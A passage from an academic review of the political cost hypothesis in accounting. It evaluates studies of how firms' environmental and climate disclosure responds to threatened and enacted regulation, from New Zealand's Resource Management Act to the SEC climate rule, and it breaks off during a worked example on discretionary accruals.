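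Milne also objected that later authors had stretched the term "political costs" until the theory became hard to distinguish from others. If bad press, a consumer boycott and a general loss of public esteem all count as political costs, then any disclosure that legitimacy theory can explain is also evidence for the political cost hypothesis. Toms cites Milne among several critics when he complains that studies of social disclosure often have too little theory behind them or fail to discriminate between hypotheses.

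Gray, Kouhy and Lavers (1995), in *Corporate social and environmental reporting*, argued that political economy, legitimacy and stakeholder theories need not compete, because they can describe the same behaviour at different levels. (Stakeholder theory explains disclosure by the power of the groups on which a firm depends.) Using the theories together is a reasonable way to interpret a company's reports, but researchers can tell whether the threat of a law caused those reports only if the political cost hypothesis predicts something that the other theories don't.

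A defender of the hypothesis can restore the distinction by counting only losses that come from government action or from pressure for it. But most of the comparisons above would then no longer be evidence for the hypothesis, because size, industry and press coverage measure a firm's exposure to the public as much as its exposure to the legislature.

Milne concluded, more harshly still, that the evidence largely fails to support a positive accounting theory of social disclosure. Poor measures could explain the weak results, because random error in a measure of political visibility tends to push its estimated effect towards zero and may hide a real relationship. This is a fair defence of the hypothesis against negative findings, but it does not strengthen the positive ones, because large firms may have disclosed more due to their resources, investors or number of factories rather than their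 political visibility.

Better research designs can address both the overlap between theories and the weak measures. For example, a study could compare firms that a bill would only just cover with firms it would only just exclude. Such designs cannot establish what Watts and Zimmerman meant by media campaigns, but their meaning does not affect how firms behave.

### Measuring political pressure from a firm's own words

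Hossain and colleagues (2025), in *Environmental performance drivers*, replaced firm size with measures taken from the text of annual reports. They studied non-financial firms in the FTSE All-Share Index, which covers companies of widely different sizes on the London market, from 2013 to 2022. They built indices of political cost pressure, regulatory compliance, penalties and fines, strategic and risk management, and the expectations of markets and society. They then related these indices to Scope 1 carbon emissions (from sources the firm owns or controls) and Scope 2 emissions (from producing the energy it buys).

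Higher political cost pressure went with lower emissions of both kinds, and the relationship was strongest for text about regulation and penalties. It also held for emissions in later years. The model used firm fixed effects, which compare each firm with itself over time, so a firm's permanent characteristics, such as always having been large, cannot produce the result. The researchers also used two-stage least squares to try to isolate changes in pressure that emissions did not cause.

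This is clearly better than comparing large and small firms in a single year. The outcome is also harder to manipulate than a count of sentences, because Britain has required listed companies to publish their greenhouse gas emissions since 2013. Hossain and colleagues concluded that mandatory disclosure and outside scrutiny lead firms to improve their environmental performance.

An index based on the number of sentences firms write about regulation may reflect how much they choose to disclose rather than how much pressure they face. If two firms face the same proposed law, and one writes twenty sentences about regulation while the other writes two, the index will be far higher for the first. The error may also be systematic. Voluntary disclosure theory predicts that a firm that has cut its emissions will disclose its good compliance record, while a firm that fears a law may avoid the subject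 and so score low despite being under great pressure.

Using such an index to explain emissions is defensible because emissions are distinct from what a firm writes, but using it to explain disclosure would be circular. A firm that writes long reports would score high on both pressure and disclosure, so the two would be correlated even if politics influenced neither. To test a theory of disclosure, the measure of pressure must come from a source the firm does not control, such as the text of a bill, committee votes or a public register of fines.

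The emphasis on penalties raises a separate doubt, because the political cost hypothesis, as applied to a threatened rule, concerns costs a firm might still avoid. A fine is a cost the government has already imposed, and a firm that cleans up after paying one may simply be obeying the law. British electricity also became much cleaner during the decade, which lowered Scope 2 emissions even for firms that did nothing. If firms wrote more about climate regulation in those years, the two trends would be correlated unless the model removed changes common to all firms.

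Researchers can avoid relying on a firm's own account of its troubles by studying events that the firm did not choose. In *Greening Up Their Act*, Dhole and Truong (2026) describe research with Pradip Banerjee and Sudipta Bose on American firms from 2002 to 2019. Among other methods, they used the trade war between the United States and China and the BP oil spill as outside shocks, and they concluded that political risk leads firms to make real cuts in emissions. However, legitimacy theory could also explain a response to an oil spill. The trade war had little to do with environmental law, and a manufacturer that loses export orders may emit less because it makes less.

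## Disclosure before and after environmental laws

Several researchers have compared each firm's environmental disclosure before and after a law. A firm's size and other lasting features cannot by themselves explain a change in its disclosure.

The change means little unless we know how much disclosure would have grown without the law. Researchers usually estimate this from firms that the law does not affect:

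effect of the law = (change among affected firms) − (change among unaffected firms)

Suppose mining companies go from 10 sentences about the environment to 25 after a law on mine waste, while banks go from two to 10. Eight of the mining companies' 15 extra sentences may reflect a general trend, which leaves seven that the law may explain. This assumes that both groups would have added the same amount without the law, which is doubtful if public anger about mine waste led to both the law and the extra disclosure. *Environmental Disclosure Within Legal and Accounting Contexts* (Jorgensen and Soderstrom, 2007) used a survey of executives in up to 117 countries and found more reported disclosure where environmental laws were stricter. It concluded that disclosure and the rules about it develop together, although the survey measured managers' impressions rather than the contents of company reports.

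Researchers also need to know when the threat began and ended. Suppose a firm publishes 10 sentences about the environment before anyone proposes a law, 20 while legislators debate it and 22 once it is in force. A researcher who compares the second report with the third will find an increase of two sentences and may conclude that the firm hardly reacted. One who compares only the first and third will find an increase of 12, but cannot tell that 10 of them came before the law passed.

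### New Zealand's Resource Management Act

The best-known study of this kind concerns New Zealand's Resource Management Act of 1991. According to the Environment Guide's *History*, the Act completed a wholesale reform of the 1980s and brought the law on land, air and water into one statute. The Act requires companies to get permits (resource consents) for activities such as running a dairy plant, taking gravel from a river or releasing particles into the air. *Resource Consents* (Hawkes and Tozer, 2000) reports penalties of up to two years in prison and fines of up to $200,000, plus $10,000 a day for a continuing offence. Directors and managers can be personally liable.

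Lemon and Cahan (1997), in *Environmental Legislation and Environmental Disclosures*, aimed to test the political cost hypothesis more rigorously than earlier researchers had. They identified firms that the Act directly affected, instead of treating all large firms as equally exposed, and compared each firm's environmental disclosure before and after the Act. They predicted that disclosure would increase more at more politically visible firms.

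Lemon and Cahan used six measures of visibility. Because such measures often overlap, they also ran a factor analysis, a statistical method that combines measures that rise and fall together, which produced three composite measures. They recorded both whether disclosure rose and how much it changed. In general, more visible firms were more likely to increase their disclosure, under either measure of change. They concluded that the evidence supports the political cost hypothesis.

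It helps that the study measured both the amount of change in disclosure and whether disclosure increased. If a firm with 40 sentences and a firm with five both double their disclosure, the first adds 40 sentences and the second only five, so the amount of change can make firms with long reports look more responsive. The yes-or-no measure counts each firm as one increase.

However, the conclusion depends on comparing more visible firms with less visible ones, rather than firms affected by the Act with unaffected ones. If prominent companies of all kinds were expanding their environmental reporting in the early 1990s, the same pattern could have appeared without the Act.

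### Why disclosure might rise after a law passes

Once a law has passed, firms can no longer use disclosure to stop it. Lemon and Cahan were interested in the political costs that came with the Act's enactment, which makes some sense because local authorities still had to decide what each company could do. An application for a consent could involve public notice, hearings and appeals. Hawkes and Tozer explain that an unopposed application might cost little more than the fee, while a determined objector could make it cost many times as much. One port company's 1997 accounts included more than $3 million in application costs. Consents also expire, and each renewal exposes a company to new scrutiny and perhaps stricter conditions.

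A well-known company therefore had a reason to keep the support of councillors and neighbours after 1991. Local officials could impose political costs, but these differed from the costs that a threatened law creates, so evidence about one kind is only indirect evidence about the other.

Simple compliance is a less likely explanation here than for many laws because, as Hawkes and Tozer point out, the Act did not require companies to report to the public. Ordinary accounting rules could still require them to disclose large costs or possible fines, and applying for consents would have given them new facts about their sites. Companies with many sites would have had more of these facts to report, and such companies are usually also more visible.

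Hawkes and Tozer searched the annual reports of companies listed on the New Zealand stock exchange for 1996, 1997 and 1998. The share of reports that disclosed nothing about consents fell only from 73 percent in 1996 to 67 percent in 1998. The share that stated an environmental policy rose from 14 to 19 percent, but most of these policies were broad promises to limit harm. Each year, between 4 and 9 percent of companies complained about the significant cost of complying with the Act, though none of them gave details of the cost in their financial statements. These complaints seem more like arguments for loosening the law than attempts to show responsibility.

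These figures suggest that most companies' annual reports still gave little detail after the Act. Some companies, including the paper manufacturer Carter Holt Harvey, published more in separate environmental reports, which a search of annual reports would miss. The figures do not contradict the result of Lemon and Cahan's comparison, because they come from several years later and cover a narrower kind of information.

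### The worldwide rise in environmental reporting

Environmental reporting was growing in many countries around 1991, whether or not they had passed a similar law. Mathews describes a study of 234 American companies by Gamble and colleagues (1995), which found significantly more environmental disclosure in annual reports in 1989. In Australia, Deegan and Gordon found growth in company reports, and Burritt and Welch (1997) found an increase among 60 federal public bodies between 1984 and 1993. Public bodies also face political pressure, but protecting profits from regulation is not their reason for disclosing.

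The evidence for New Zealand itself is patchy. Hall (2002), in *An Exploratory Investigation Into The Corporate Social Disclosure Of Selected New Zealand Companies*, collected earlier surveys of how many companies disclosed something about the environment:

| Year | Companies surveyed | Share with environmental disclosure |
|---|---|---|
| 1976 | 100 largest | 19% |
| 1982 | 32 chosen at random | 6% |
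| 1982 | 32 chosen at random | 23% |
| 1992 | 50 largest | 33% |

Disclosure among large companies seems to have risen between 1976 and 1992. But the two surveys for 1982 differ almost fourfold, even though both used random samples of the same size, so differences between surveys may reflect the sample or the scoring more than companies' behaviour. Lemon and Cahan tracked the same firms, which avoids part of this problem.

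Robinson (1998), in *Corporate Environmental Reporting*, thought that environmental reporting was gaining momentum internationally and in New Zealand, although even four leading companies' environmental reports disclosed little. Hall found no steady growth in social disclosure, which includes environmental matters, at five large companies in conspicuous industries. Disclosure rose in 1997, fell in 1998 and was not significantly higher in 2000 than in 1996. Five companies are a small sample, but the result is a reason not to assume that visible firms always publish more each year.

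Lemon and Cahan compared firms with one another, so a worldwide trend toward more disclosure would undermine their conclusion only if visible firms joined it sooner. That is quite plausible, because visible firms have more resources and more international investors. Comparing them with equally prominent New Zealand firms that the Act hardly affected would help settle the question.

### Superfund liabilities in American reports

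In the United States, much of the research concerns Superfund, the programme Congress created in 1980 to clean up the country's worst hazardous waste sites. Amendments in 1986 extended the programme through 1991 and added $8.6 billion for clean-up, according to the GAO, Congress's audit office. The Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) can hold past and present owners of a site responsible, as well as the companies that produced or transported the waste. A company could therefore owe large sums for waste it had dumped decades earlier.

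Patten (2000), in *Changing superfund disclosure and its relation to the provision of other environmental information*, compared the 1986 and 1994 annual filings that 95 companies made to the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), the American stock-market regulator. By 1994, the companies disclosed more about both Superfund and other environmental matters. How much a company increased its other environmental disclosure was related to the change in its Superfund disclosure, after allowing for other possible influences. Patten saw this as further evidence that social disclosure depends on a company's exposure to social and political pressure.

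The rules on disclosure became stricter between those two years. In 1989 the SEC said that a company had to disclose a Superfund liability if the EPA had correctly named it as potentially responsible, it had no legal defence and its managers could not rule out a reasonable likelihood of a material effect. In October 1992 Richard Roberts, then an SEC commissioner, said that much of the recent debate about environmental disclosure had focused on Superfund. The SEC issued further guidance in 1993, in Staff Accounting Bulletin 92 (SAB 92). Some of the increase in Superfund disclosure was therefore probably compliance with the stricter rules.

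The increase in other environmental disclosure is Patten's more interesting result because it is harder to explain by rules about Superfund. But legitimacy theory, or a general move to longer environmental sections, explains it at least as well as fear of tougher clean-up law does. The SEC's interest also went beyond Superfund, since Roberts wanted its staff to check whether companies were adequately disclosing the cost of complying with the Clean Air Act.

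Timing makes the result even harder to interpret. The earlier filings cover the year Congress passed the amendments, so they do not show what companies published before the debate. In a separate sample, Gamble and colleagues found that disclosure in SEC filings grew significantly from 1989 to 1991. The *Exxon Valdez* oil spill, the first publication of data on factories' toxic releases and the SEC's new guidance all came in 1989, so comparing 1986 with 1994 cannot separate their effects from that of Superfund.

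Investors may have encouraged disclosure too. Blacconiere and Northcut (1997), in *Environmental Information and Market Reactions to Environmental Legislation*, found some evidence that share prices reacted less negatively to the 1986 amendments at chemical firms with fuller disclosures. Barth, McNichols and Wilson (1997), in *Factors Influencing Firms' Disclosures about Environmental Liabilities*, examined several motives together in industries with many Superfund sites. They found that how much firms disclosed was related to regulation and its enforcement, but also to concerns about lawsuits, negotiations and capital markets. Uncertainty over how clean-up costs would be divided also had an effect, but they found none for uncertainty about the sites themselves.

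New guidance does not always lead to more disclosure. Freedman and Stagliano (2007), in *Some New Evidence on the Effectiveness of Authoritative Environmental Reporting Guidance*, scored the reports of 126 companies with Superfund exposure before and after the accounting profession issued new guidance in 1996. Neither the amount nor the quality of disclosure improved overall in the two years after the guidance took effect. The companies may have made most of the necessary changes by 1996, after several years of pressure from the SEC. Researchers therefore cannot assume that an increase in disclosure after a new rule is due to compliance.

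### Chemical companies and SAB 92

SAB 92 expanded what companies had to disclose about environmental lawsuits and uncertainties that could affect their finances. Bewley and Magness (2008), in *The Impact of a Change in Regulation on Environmental Disclosure*, studied the annual reports of American chemical companies during this change. Some companies stood out, first by disclosing environmental liabilities that many others did not, and later by disclosing other forward-looking financial information.

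Bewley and Magness initially interpreted this as signalling, the behaviour that voluntary disclosure theory describes. The emissions data did not support that interpretation, because the companies that seemed to be signalling emitted more pollution per dollar of assets than the others.

Their alternative explanation was that heavy polluters had less to lose than before by discussing their liabilities, because the public was already worried about the chemical industry and could look up companies' emissions. In the formula for a firm's expected costs, this is a fall in c(d), the cost of disclosure. The explanation does not require managers to believe that their reports will change the law.

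The result is also compatible with the political cost hypothesis, because heavy polluters usually have more to lose from stricter environmental law. But the new rule could produce the same pattern even if managers had no political motive. Jorgensen and Soderstrom describe a model by Li, Richardson and Thornton (1997) in which managers voluntarily disclose small environmental liabilities and conceal large ones, because investors cannot tell whether a silent manager has anything to disclose. A disclosure rule then mainly reveals the large liabilities. If heavy polluters tend to have larger liabilities, they will disclose more under the rule.

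### Europe's reporting directives

In 2014 the European Union adopted a directive that required large listed firms to publish annual reports on social and environmental matters, beginning with the 2017 financial year. In *Real Effects of a Widespread CSR Reporting Mandate*, Fiechter, Hitz and Lehmann (2022) found that the firms it covered increased their corporate social responsibility (CSR) activities, starting before the directive took effect.

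The firms could no longer prevent the directive, although national governments still had to write it into their own laws and could settle some of the details. The simplest explanation is that firms improved their environmental conduct because they would soon have to describe it. Fiechter and colleagues' result is therefore good evidence that firms prepare for laws, but weak evidence that they try to prevent them.

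Kosi and Relard (2023) studied how firms reported as the EU prepared to replace its 2014 directive with the stricter Corporate Sustainability Reporting Directive, which would cover many more firms. Companies that the new directive would cover for the first time did not increase their voluntary reporting. Companies already under the 2014 directive improved the quality of their reports after the EU announced and passed the new one, which Kosi and Relard interpreted as early implementation.

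The newly covered companies faced an entirely new duty, so their lack of response is some evidence against the idea that firms disclose to avoid regulation. This evidence is not decisive, because each company may have been relying on others to make the effort. But it does show that firms do not necessarily report early, even when a reporting requirement is definite.

### Which studies observed a threat?

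Disclosure can serve different purposes at each stage of a law, so the date of the evidence limits what we can infer about a firm's motive.

| Stage of the law | What disclosure could achieve | Studies with evidence from this stage |
|---|---|---|
| Threatened | Prevent, delay or soften the law | Kosi and Relard, between announcement and passage |
| Enacted, awaiting effect | Prepare for the law, or influence its details | Fiechter and colleagues; Kosi and Relard, after passage |
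| In force | Comply, or influence how officials apply the law | Lemon and Cahan; Patten; Bewley and Magness, after SAB 92; Freedman and Stagliano |

Most of the studies that found the clearest increases in disclosure measured it after a law or rule was in force. Of these, Lemon and Cahan's result supports the political cost hypothesis most strongly, because the Resource Management Act did not require public reports and firms' visibility helped predict which of them disclosed more. The result is better evidence for the broad claim that visible firms respond to political pressure than for the narrower claim that firms disclose to stop a law from passing.

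One American study comes closer to observing companies under the threat of regulation. Mathews reports that Walden and Schwartz (1997) followed 53 companies in four industries and found more environmental disclosure in 1989 than in 1988, and more again in 1990. Congress passed the Oil Pollution Act in August 1990, so many of the reports for 1989 would have appeared while legislators were still considering it. Walden and Schwartz thought the companies were acting in their own interest under perceived pressure from public policy. But the *Exxon Valdez* spill had prompted both the bill and public anger, so we cannot tell from the timing whether the companies were responding to the bill or to the anger.

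Later events in New Zealand could separate some of these motives. According to the Environment Guide, the government replaced the Resource Management Act with two new statutes in 2023, which were repealed shortly afterwards. If the companies that expected to lose most from the new statutes published more as enactment approached and less after the repeal, while similar companies with less to lose did not, a worldwide rise in reporting could not easily explain the difference.

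## Climate disclosure under threatened regulation

American climate policy tests the political cost hypothesis better than most environmental laws do, because the federal government has several times threatened rules that never took effect. Companies that disclosed more during these episodes were not yet complying with a rule, though they may have been preparing for one. In 2009 the House of Representatives passed a bill to cap greenhouse gas emissions, but the Senate never passed it. In 2014 the EPA proposed the Clean Power Plan, which would have limited carbon dioxide from existing power stations. The Supreme Court suspended the plan in 2016, and the Trump administration later repealed it. The SEC proposed a rule on climate reporting in 2022, adopted it in 2024 and suspended it within a month.

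Much of the evidence comes from CDP, formerly the Carbon Disclosure Project, a non-profit that sends companies a yearly questionnaire about climate change. Hsueh (2016), in *What Explains Participation and Effort in Voluntary Climate Action by Businesses?*, reports that CDP sends it on behalf of more than 800 institutional investors and that companies can decline to answer without a direct penalty. In the years Hsueh studied, CDP gave each respondent a disclosure score out of 100, with the most points for questions about emissions and climate-related risks and opportunities. The score mainly measured how complete the answers were, so a heavy polluter that reported everything could outscore a cleaner company that reported little.

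Because the request comes from investors, a company that answers may be trying to please its shareholders rather than to hold off a law.

### State rules and shareholder resolutions

Reid and Toffel (2009), in *Responding to public and private politics*, examined investor and government pressure on large American companies. They measured investor pressure by shareholder resolutions, which are proposals that shareholders put to a vote at a company's annual meeting, and government pressure by the threat of state regulation aimed at particular industries. For each, they looked for an effect on the targeted companies and a spillover to other companies.

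They found all four effects. A company was more likely to disclose its climate strategy if shareholders had filed a resolution against it or others in its industry. It was also more likely to disclose if states threatened to regulate its industry or aimed regulations at other industries.

The political cost hypothesis predicts the direct effect of state threats. The study's measure of shareholder resolutions also helps, although it captures only part of the pressure from investors, because a large fund can make the same demand in a private meeting.

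The spillover between industries is harder to interpret. A retailer gains nothing by helping to prevent a rule on power stations, but it may worry that its own industry will be next. Reid and Toffel instead drew on research into social movements, where a challenge to one company can change what other companies regard as normal. That explanation is closer to legitimacy theory than to the political cost hypothesis.

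Spillovers also make the effect of a threat difficult to measure. Suppose that after a state threatens to regulate one industry, the share of companies that disclose rises by ten percentage points in that industry and by four points elsewhere. The usual method subtracts the second figure from the first, which gives an effect of six points. This is correct if the four-point rise elsewhere reflects a general trend, but too low if the threat also caused that rise.

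Local politics may explain part of the result. *Political environment and voluntary disclosure in the U.S.* found that S&P 500 companies based in more Democratic states were more likely to disclose climate information to CDP. Those states are probably also more likely to threaten climate rules, but companies there might have disclosed anyway because their employees, customers and managers favoured it. Comparing threatened and unthreatened industries within the same state would largely remove this problem.

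### American companies and the Clean Power Plan

In a preliminary 2016 draft, Hsueh compared companies based in the United States with foreign ones. The sample was 682 companies that were among the world's 500 largest by market value at some point between 2011 and 2015. President Obama announced a series of executive actions on climate change during this period. Hsueh argued that the announcements came as a shock to U.S. companies, which had not expected federal regulation because Congress had failed to pass climate legislation.

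Hsueh modelled the decision to answer CDP separately from the decision about how much to report. An average score mixes the two. If one company in ten starts answering and scores 80, the group's average rises by eight points even though no other company's score has changed.

American companies became more likely to answer, and disclosed more, relative to companies elsewhere. Hsueh later summarised a revised version of the research in The Regulatory Review's *Credible and Stable Regulation Encourages Voluntary Climate Action* (2018). This version dated the threat to 2014 and 2015, when the Clean Power Plan was pending, and again found a sharper increase among American companies. The draft had dated the announcements from 2012, which left only one earlier year for comparison. The later date leaves three, which makes it easier to see whether the two groups were already diverging.

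The comparison with foreign companies removes worldwide trends, including any general rise in investors' interest in climate change, but not any additional rise among American investors. American companies may also have been catching up, since the draft found that on average they were less likely than others to disclose. Scores are capped at 100, and by 2015 the median across all the companies was close to 90, so companies with lower scores had more room to improve.

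A more serious weakness is that Hsueh's comparison by country does not show whether the most exposed industries reacted most, although the model allowed for lasting differences between industries. Most of the world's largest companies do not own power stations, so if political costs drove disclosure, it should have risen most at American electricity companies and barely at all at American banks or drug makers.

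It is also unclear how threatened companies felt. Ramadorai and Zeni examined what companies reported about the likely impact of future climate regulation. On average, companies expected less and less impact between 2011 and 2015, and their emissions rose. Over the same years, the average CDP score in Hsueh's sample rose from 47 to about 60. Concern could still have grown among American companies in 2014 and 2015, but the averages make it doubtful that fear of regulation caused the general rise in disclosure.

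Expectations of climate regulation rose in 2016, after governments agreed to the Paris climate accord, and companies cut their emissions sharply. This is stronger evidence that expected regulation affects companies' emissions than that it affects their disclosure.

Hsueh also found that companies were more likely to answer CDP if they had a senior manager or board committee responsible for climate change. Such companies already collect much of the information, so disclosure costs them less. But the draft probably overstated how much a company's internal arrangements matter. Hsueh assumed that a company that first answered in 2015 had no climate strategy before then, and this assumption by itself creates a link between having a strategy and disclosing.

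### Reported reductions and rising emissions

A company threatened with regulation can respond by disclosing more without giving an accurate picture of its emissions. Kim and Lyon (2011) studied the US Energy Department's voluntary greenhouse gas registry, which Lyon and Maxwell use as an example of greenwash. Participating electricity companies reported reductions from projects they chose, while their total emissions rose and those of non-participants fell.

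The reported reductions can still be real. Suppose a power company saves 100,000 tons of carbon dioxide by refitting one plant and emits an extra 500,000 tons by running another for longer. It can register a reduction of 100,000 tons in a year when its total emissions rose by 400,000. Reporting this way can benefit the company if outsiders are unlikely to discover the increase at the other plant.

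Investor pressure is a less obvious explanation here than for CDP, because the companies were reporting to a government department. A trend common to the whole electricity industry cannot explain the result, since participants and non-participants moved in opposite directions. Regional growth might explain it, because a utility in a fast-growing state has to generate more power and may also attract more attention from regulators and campaigners.

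The result fits the political cost hypothesis reasonably well, because companies with rising emissions have the most to lose from a future limit on carbon. Legitimacy theory also predicts that they will try to look better than they are. Some companies may have registered reductions in the hope that a later law would give them credit. Voluntary disclosure theory fits the result least well, since the companies with falling emissions stayed out.

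The registry also shows why a count of reports is a poor measure of transparency. CDP asks for company-wide emissions and gives credit for outside verification, which makes this kind of selection harder but not impossible.

### After the 2016 election

If regulatory threats raise disclosure, disclosure should fall when the threats recede. American climate policy reversed abruptly in 2016. According to *Climate Regulatory Risk* (2026), the Paris Agreement of December 2015 signalled a substantial shift toward a lower-carbon economy, but eleven months later Donald Trump, who strongly supported the oil and gas industry, won the presidency. Ramelli, Wagner and colleagues (2018) concluded in *Investor Rewards to Climate Responsibility* that the election and the choice of a climate sceptic to lead the EPA drastically lowered expectations about climate policy.

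Across 170 large American firms, standalone social responsibility reports contained, on average, about as much on climate change in 2017 and 2018 as in 2014 and 2015. Disclosure changed more favourably at companies in carbon-intensive industries than at others, and less favourably at companies based in states that had strongly supported Trump.

The result for carbon-intensive industries is evidence against the political cost hypothesis. Those companies gained most from the weaker threat of regulation, so under the hypothesis they should have cut disclosure most. Legitimacy theory explains the pattern better, because public concern about climate change continued and may have grown as the government withdrew. Companies in Republican states may have faced less of that concern. Investor demand may also explain the pattern, since shareholders who expect states or later governments to act still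 want to know a company's emissions.

*Chitchat with AI*, a 2025 analysis of companies' answers to CDP, found that participation fell sharply around 2017 and 2018, particularly in the United States, China and Brazil. An American election cannot easily explain the declines in China and Brazil. CDP also introduced a new reporting framework in 2018 that required more work, which may have discouraged companies everywhere.

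### The SEC's climate rule

The SEC's rule is the clearest case of a threatened duty to disclose. Kirkland & Ellis' *SEC Proposes New Climate Disclosure Requirements* (2022) explained that the original proposal covered climate risks, their management and emissions. It included Scope 3 emissions, which come from a company's suppliers and the use of its products. The final version dropped Scope 3 and required only larger companies to report Scope 1 and Scope 2 emissions, and only if those were material, meaning important to a reasonable investor. The SEC's *Rescission of Climate-Related Disclosure Rules* (2026) describes what happened next.

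| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| March 2022 | The SEC proposes the rule |
| March 2024 | The SEC adopts a weaker version by three votes to two |
| April 2024 | The SEC suspends the rule while opponents challenge it in court |
| March 2025 | The SEC stops defending the rule |
| September 2025 | The court puts the case on hold until the SEC reconsiders or defends the rule |
| May 2026 | The SEC proposes to rescind the rule entirely |

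DLA Piper's *SEC published a proposal to formally rescind its landmark 2024 climate-related disclosure* (2026) reports that a coalition of state attorneys general and businesses asked the court in May 2026 to either strike down the rule or hear the case. The SEC had not announced a final rescission by early December 2026, so the rule still exists, but companies have never had to follow it.

Some opponents told the SEC in 2022 that the rule was unnecessary because companies' voluntary reporting already served investors well enough. Preemptive disclosure is supposed to make this argument possible, but any company could make it by citing other companies' reports, which is the free-rider problem again. The SEC adopted the rule anyway. When it later changed its position, it argued mainly that it lacked the legal authority and that the costs were too high, although it also expected companies to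 keep providing information that investors wanted.

A company could also benefit from reporting early without influencing the SEC, because early disclosure reduces its loss if the rule takes effect. The agency estimated that each main requirement would cost an affected company roughly $100,000 to $530,000 to set up, and noted that companies with similar disclosures already in place would save less from repeal. These costs are small for a company of Exxon's size. If very large companies were trying to prevent the rule, they were probably more worried about lawsuits, revealing commercial secrets, or the stricter climate laws that published emissions data might encourage.

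Disclosure grew while the rule was pending. SEC staff searched 87,865 annual reports filed from 2016 to 2025 for terms such as "climate change" and "greenhouse gas". The share containing at least one of these terms rose over the decade, particularly from 2021. The staff also found that 21 percent of 5,391 companies reported Scope 1 or Scope 2 emissions for 2022, and about 23 percent for 2023. Among the largest class of filers, the share rose from 51 to about 55 percent.

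The word search is weak evidence of voluntary disclosure. Existing rules required companies to discuss climate change if it had a material effect on them. A company that only warned investors about the cost of the SEC's proposed rule could also count as disclosing climate information. The SEC did not claim to have found the cause of the increase.

Companies' climate targets are more informative, because the proposal gave companies a reason not to announce them. Companies with public goals would have faced extra disclosure requirements, according to Kirkland & Ellis. Yet the share of companies in the Russell 3000, an index of about 3,000 large American companies, with a disclosed target rose from 22 percent in 2021 to 41 percent in 2024, according to figures cited by the SEC. Pressure from investors, customers or foreign governments must have outweighed the deterrent, unless companies thought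 targets would help prevent the rule.

Some companies may have changed their conduct before deciding what to disclose. *Real Effects of Proposed Scope 3 Disclosures* (2025) examines whether companies adjusted their supply chains before they knew whether the SEC's final rule would cover Scope 3. Replacing a high-emission supplier lowers the emissions a company might later have to report, but this looks more like preparation for the rule than an attempt to stop it. California legislators had also introduced their own emissions-reporting bill shortly before the SEC's proposal, so the federal rule was not the only threat.

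### The fall in reporting in 2025

Voluntary reporting fell after the federal threat receded. Trellis' *Publication of sustainability reports has dropped by half this year* (2025) reports that 432 of the 3,000 largest American companies published sustainability reports in the first half of 2025, down from 831 a year earlier. The figures come from The Conference Board, a business research group. Orrick's *How Major Corporations Are Changing Their Sustainability Reporting Practices* (2025) found a smaller fall of 26 percent among S&P 500 companies over the same months.

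Many companies published their sustainability reports late rather than not at all. Trellis' *Hundreds of companies skipped publishing sustainability reports in 2025* (2026) found that the number of reports fell by 17 percent over the whole of 2025, the first decline in the survey's five years. Close to 300 companies that had published in 2024 did not do so in 2025, and most of the decline came from small and medium-sized companies. The *2026 State of Corporate Sustainability Disclosure Report* (2026) found that the share of S&P 500 companies publishing a report fell by 6.8 percentage points.

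Fewer companies disclosed climate targets as well. Jones, in *Emission Impossible*, reports that 84 percent of the S&P 500 and 34 percent of the Russell 3000 did so in 2025. The SEC's figures for 2024 were 87 and 41 percent, though the two counts may not be exactly comparable. By contrast, the share of the largest filers that mentioned climate change or emissions in their annual reports to the SEC rose slightly, from 79 to 81 percent. Companies cut the disclosures they were most free to drop and kept the references that securities law might require.

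The timing fits the political cost hypothesis, but the SEC's rule is unlikely to be the main cause, because its emissions requirements applied to larger companies and most of the missing reports were from smaller ones. Larger companies may have kept reporting because they still faced rules elsewhere. California's SB 253 requires companies with more than $1 billion in annual revenue that do business in the state to report their emissions. *What's next for California's climate laws following an appeals court split decision* (Mirza, 2026) reports that in November 2026 an appeals court let Scope 1 and Scope 2 reporting under that law proceed but halted Scope 3 reporting and a separate law on climate-related financial risks. The threat of regulation fell more for smaller companies, which may be why they stopped reporting, but reporting also costs them more relative to their size.

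The remaining rules may themselves have reduced voluntary reporting. Fenwick's *Sustainability Reporting is Down in 2025* (2025) cites The Conference Board's view that many companies were delaying reports while they worked out how to comply with European and Californian requirements. If so, approaching regulation temporarily reduced disclosure, whereas the simple version of the hypothesis predicts an increase.

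The federal government had also become hostile to climate action. According to Trellis, one likely reason for the delays was that companies needed to rewrite their sustainability messages in response to the Trump administration's attacks. A company that fears punishment for promoting its climate work has a political reason to say less about it. The broad hypothesis, that companies use their reports to reduce political costs, can therefore explain the fall even if the SEC's abandoned rule had no effect. A count of reports cannot show whether companies disclosed less because they no longer feared regulation or because they had begun to fear retaliation.

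Weaker pressure from investors is at least as plausible a cause, and Trellis cites it along with the risk of greenwashing accusations. That pressure may weaken further. *SEC Move Would Make it Harder for Shareholders to Push Companies* (Attanayake, 2026) describes an SEC plan that would make it harder for shareholders to bring proposals on climate action. These proposals do not bind companies, but managers can feel pressure to take them seriously. Because the SEC is also withdrawing its disclosure rule at about the same time, it will be difficult to attribute a further fall in reporting to either change.

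## Earnings management and lobbying under the same threats

A company can disclose more to protect itself from a new law, but Watts and Zimmerman also expected companies to lobby and to choose accounting methods that keep reported profit down. If political costs drive disclosure, companies with the most to lose should also do these things, unless disclosure alone protects them well enough.

Accounting records also help to separate the political cost hypothesis from rival explanations. A company that publishes more about its emissions may be trying to please investors. But investors seldom reward lower profit, so investor demand is a poor explanation when a company reports unusually low profit while legislators debate a law that would hurt it.

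### Estimating discretionary accruals

Earnings management means using accounting discretion to raise or lower reported profit. Managers can do this because profit differs from cash flow. A company that sells on credit records the sale before the customer pays, and one that buys a machine spreads the cost over many years. Accountants call these differences accruals, and some depend on judgement. A manager who sets aside more for unpaid bills or future lawsuits lowers this year's profit without changing this year's cash flow.

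Outsiders cannot observe a manager's reasons, so researchers estimate what a company's accruals would normally be and treat the rest as discretionary. The usual method comes from Jennifer Jones's 1991 study of companies during investigations into import relief. Choi and Lai (2025), in *E vs. G*, a study of Chinese polluters, use a common version:

expected accruals / A = b₁ × (1 / A) + b₂ × (change in revenue − change in receivables) / A + b₃ × PPE / A

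Here A is total assets at the start of the year, receivables are what customers owe, and PPE is property, plant and equipment. Researchers estimate the three coefficients from companies in the same industry and year. The formula includes revenue because a growing company usually has more inventory and unpaid invoices, and PPE because depreciation lowers profit without using cash.

Suppose a chemical company starts the year with assets of $1 billion and has plant worth $600 million. The change in its revenue minus the change in its receivables is $80 million. If b₂ is 0.10, b₃ is −0.08 and b₁ is small enough to ignore, expected accruals are 0.10 × 80 − 0.08 × 600, or −$40 million.

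| | $ million | Share of opening assets |
|---|---|---|
| Operating profit | 50 | 5% |
| Cash from operations | 110 | 11% |
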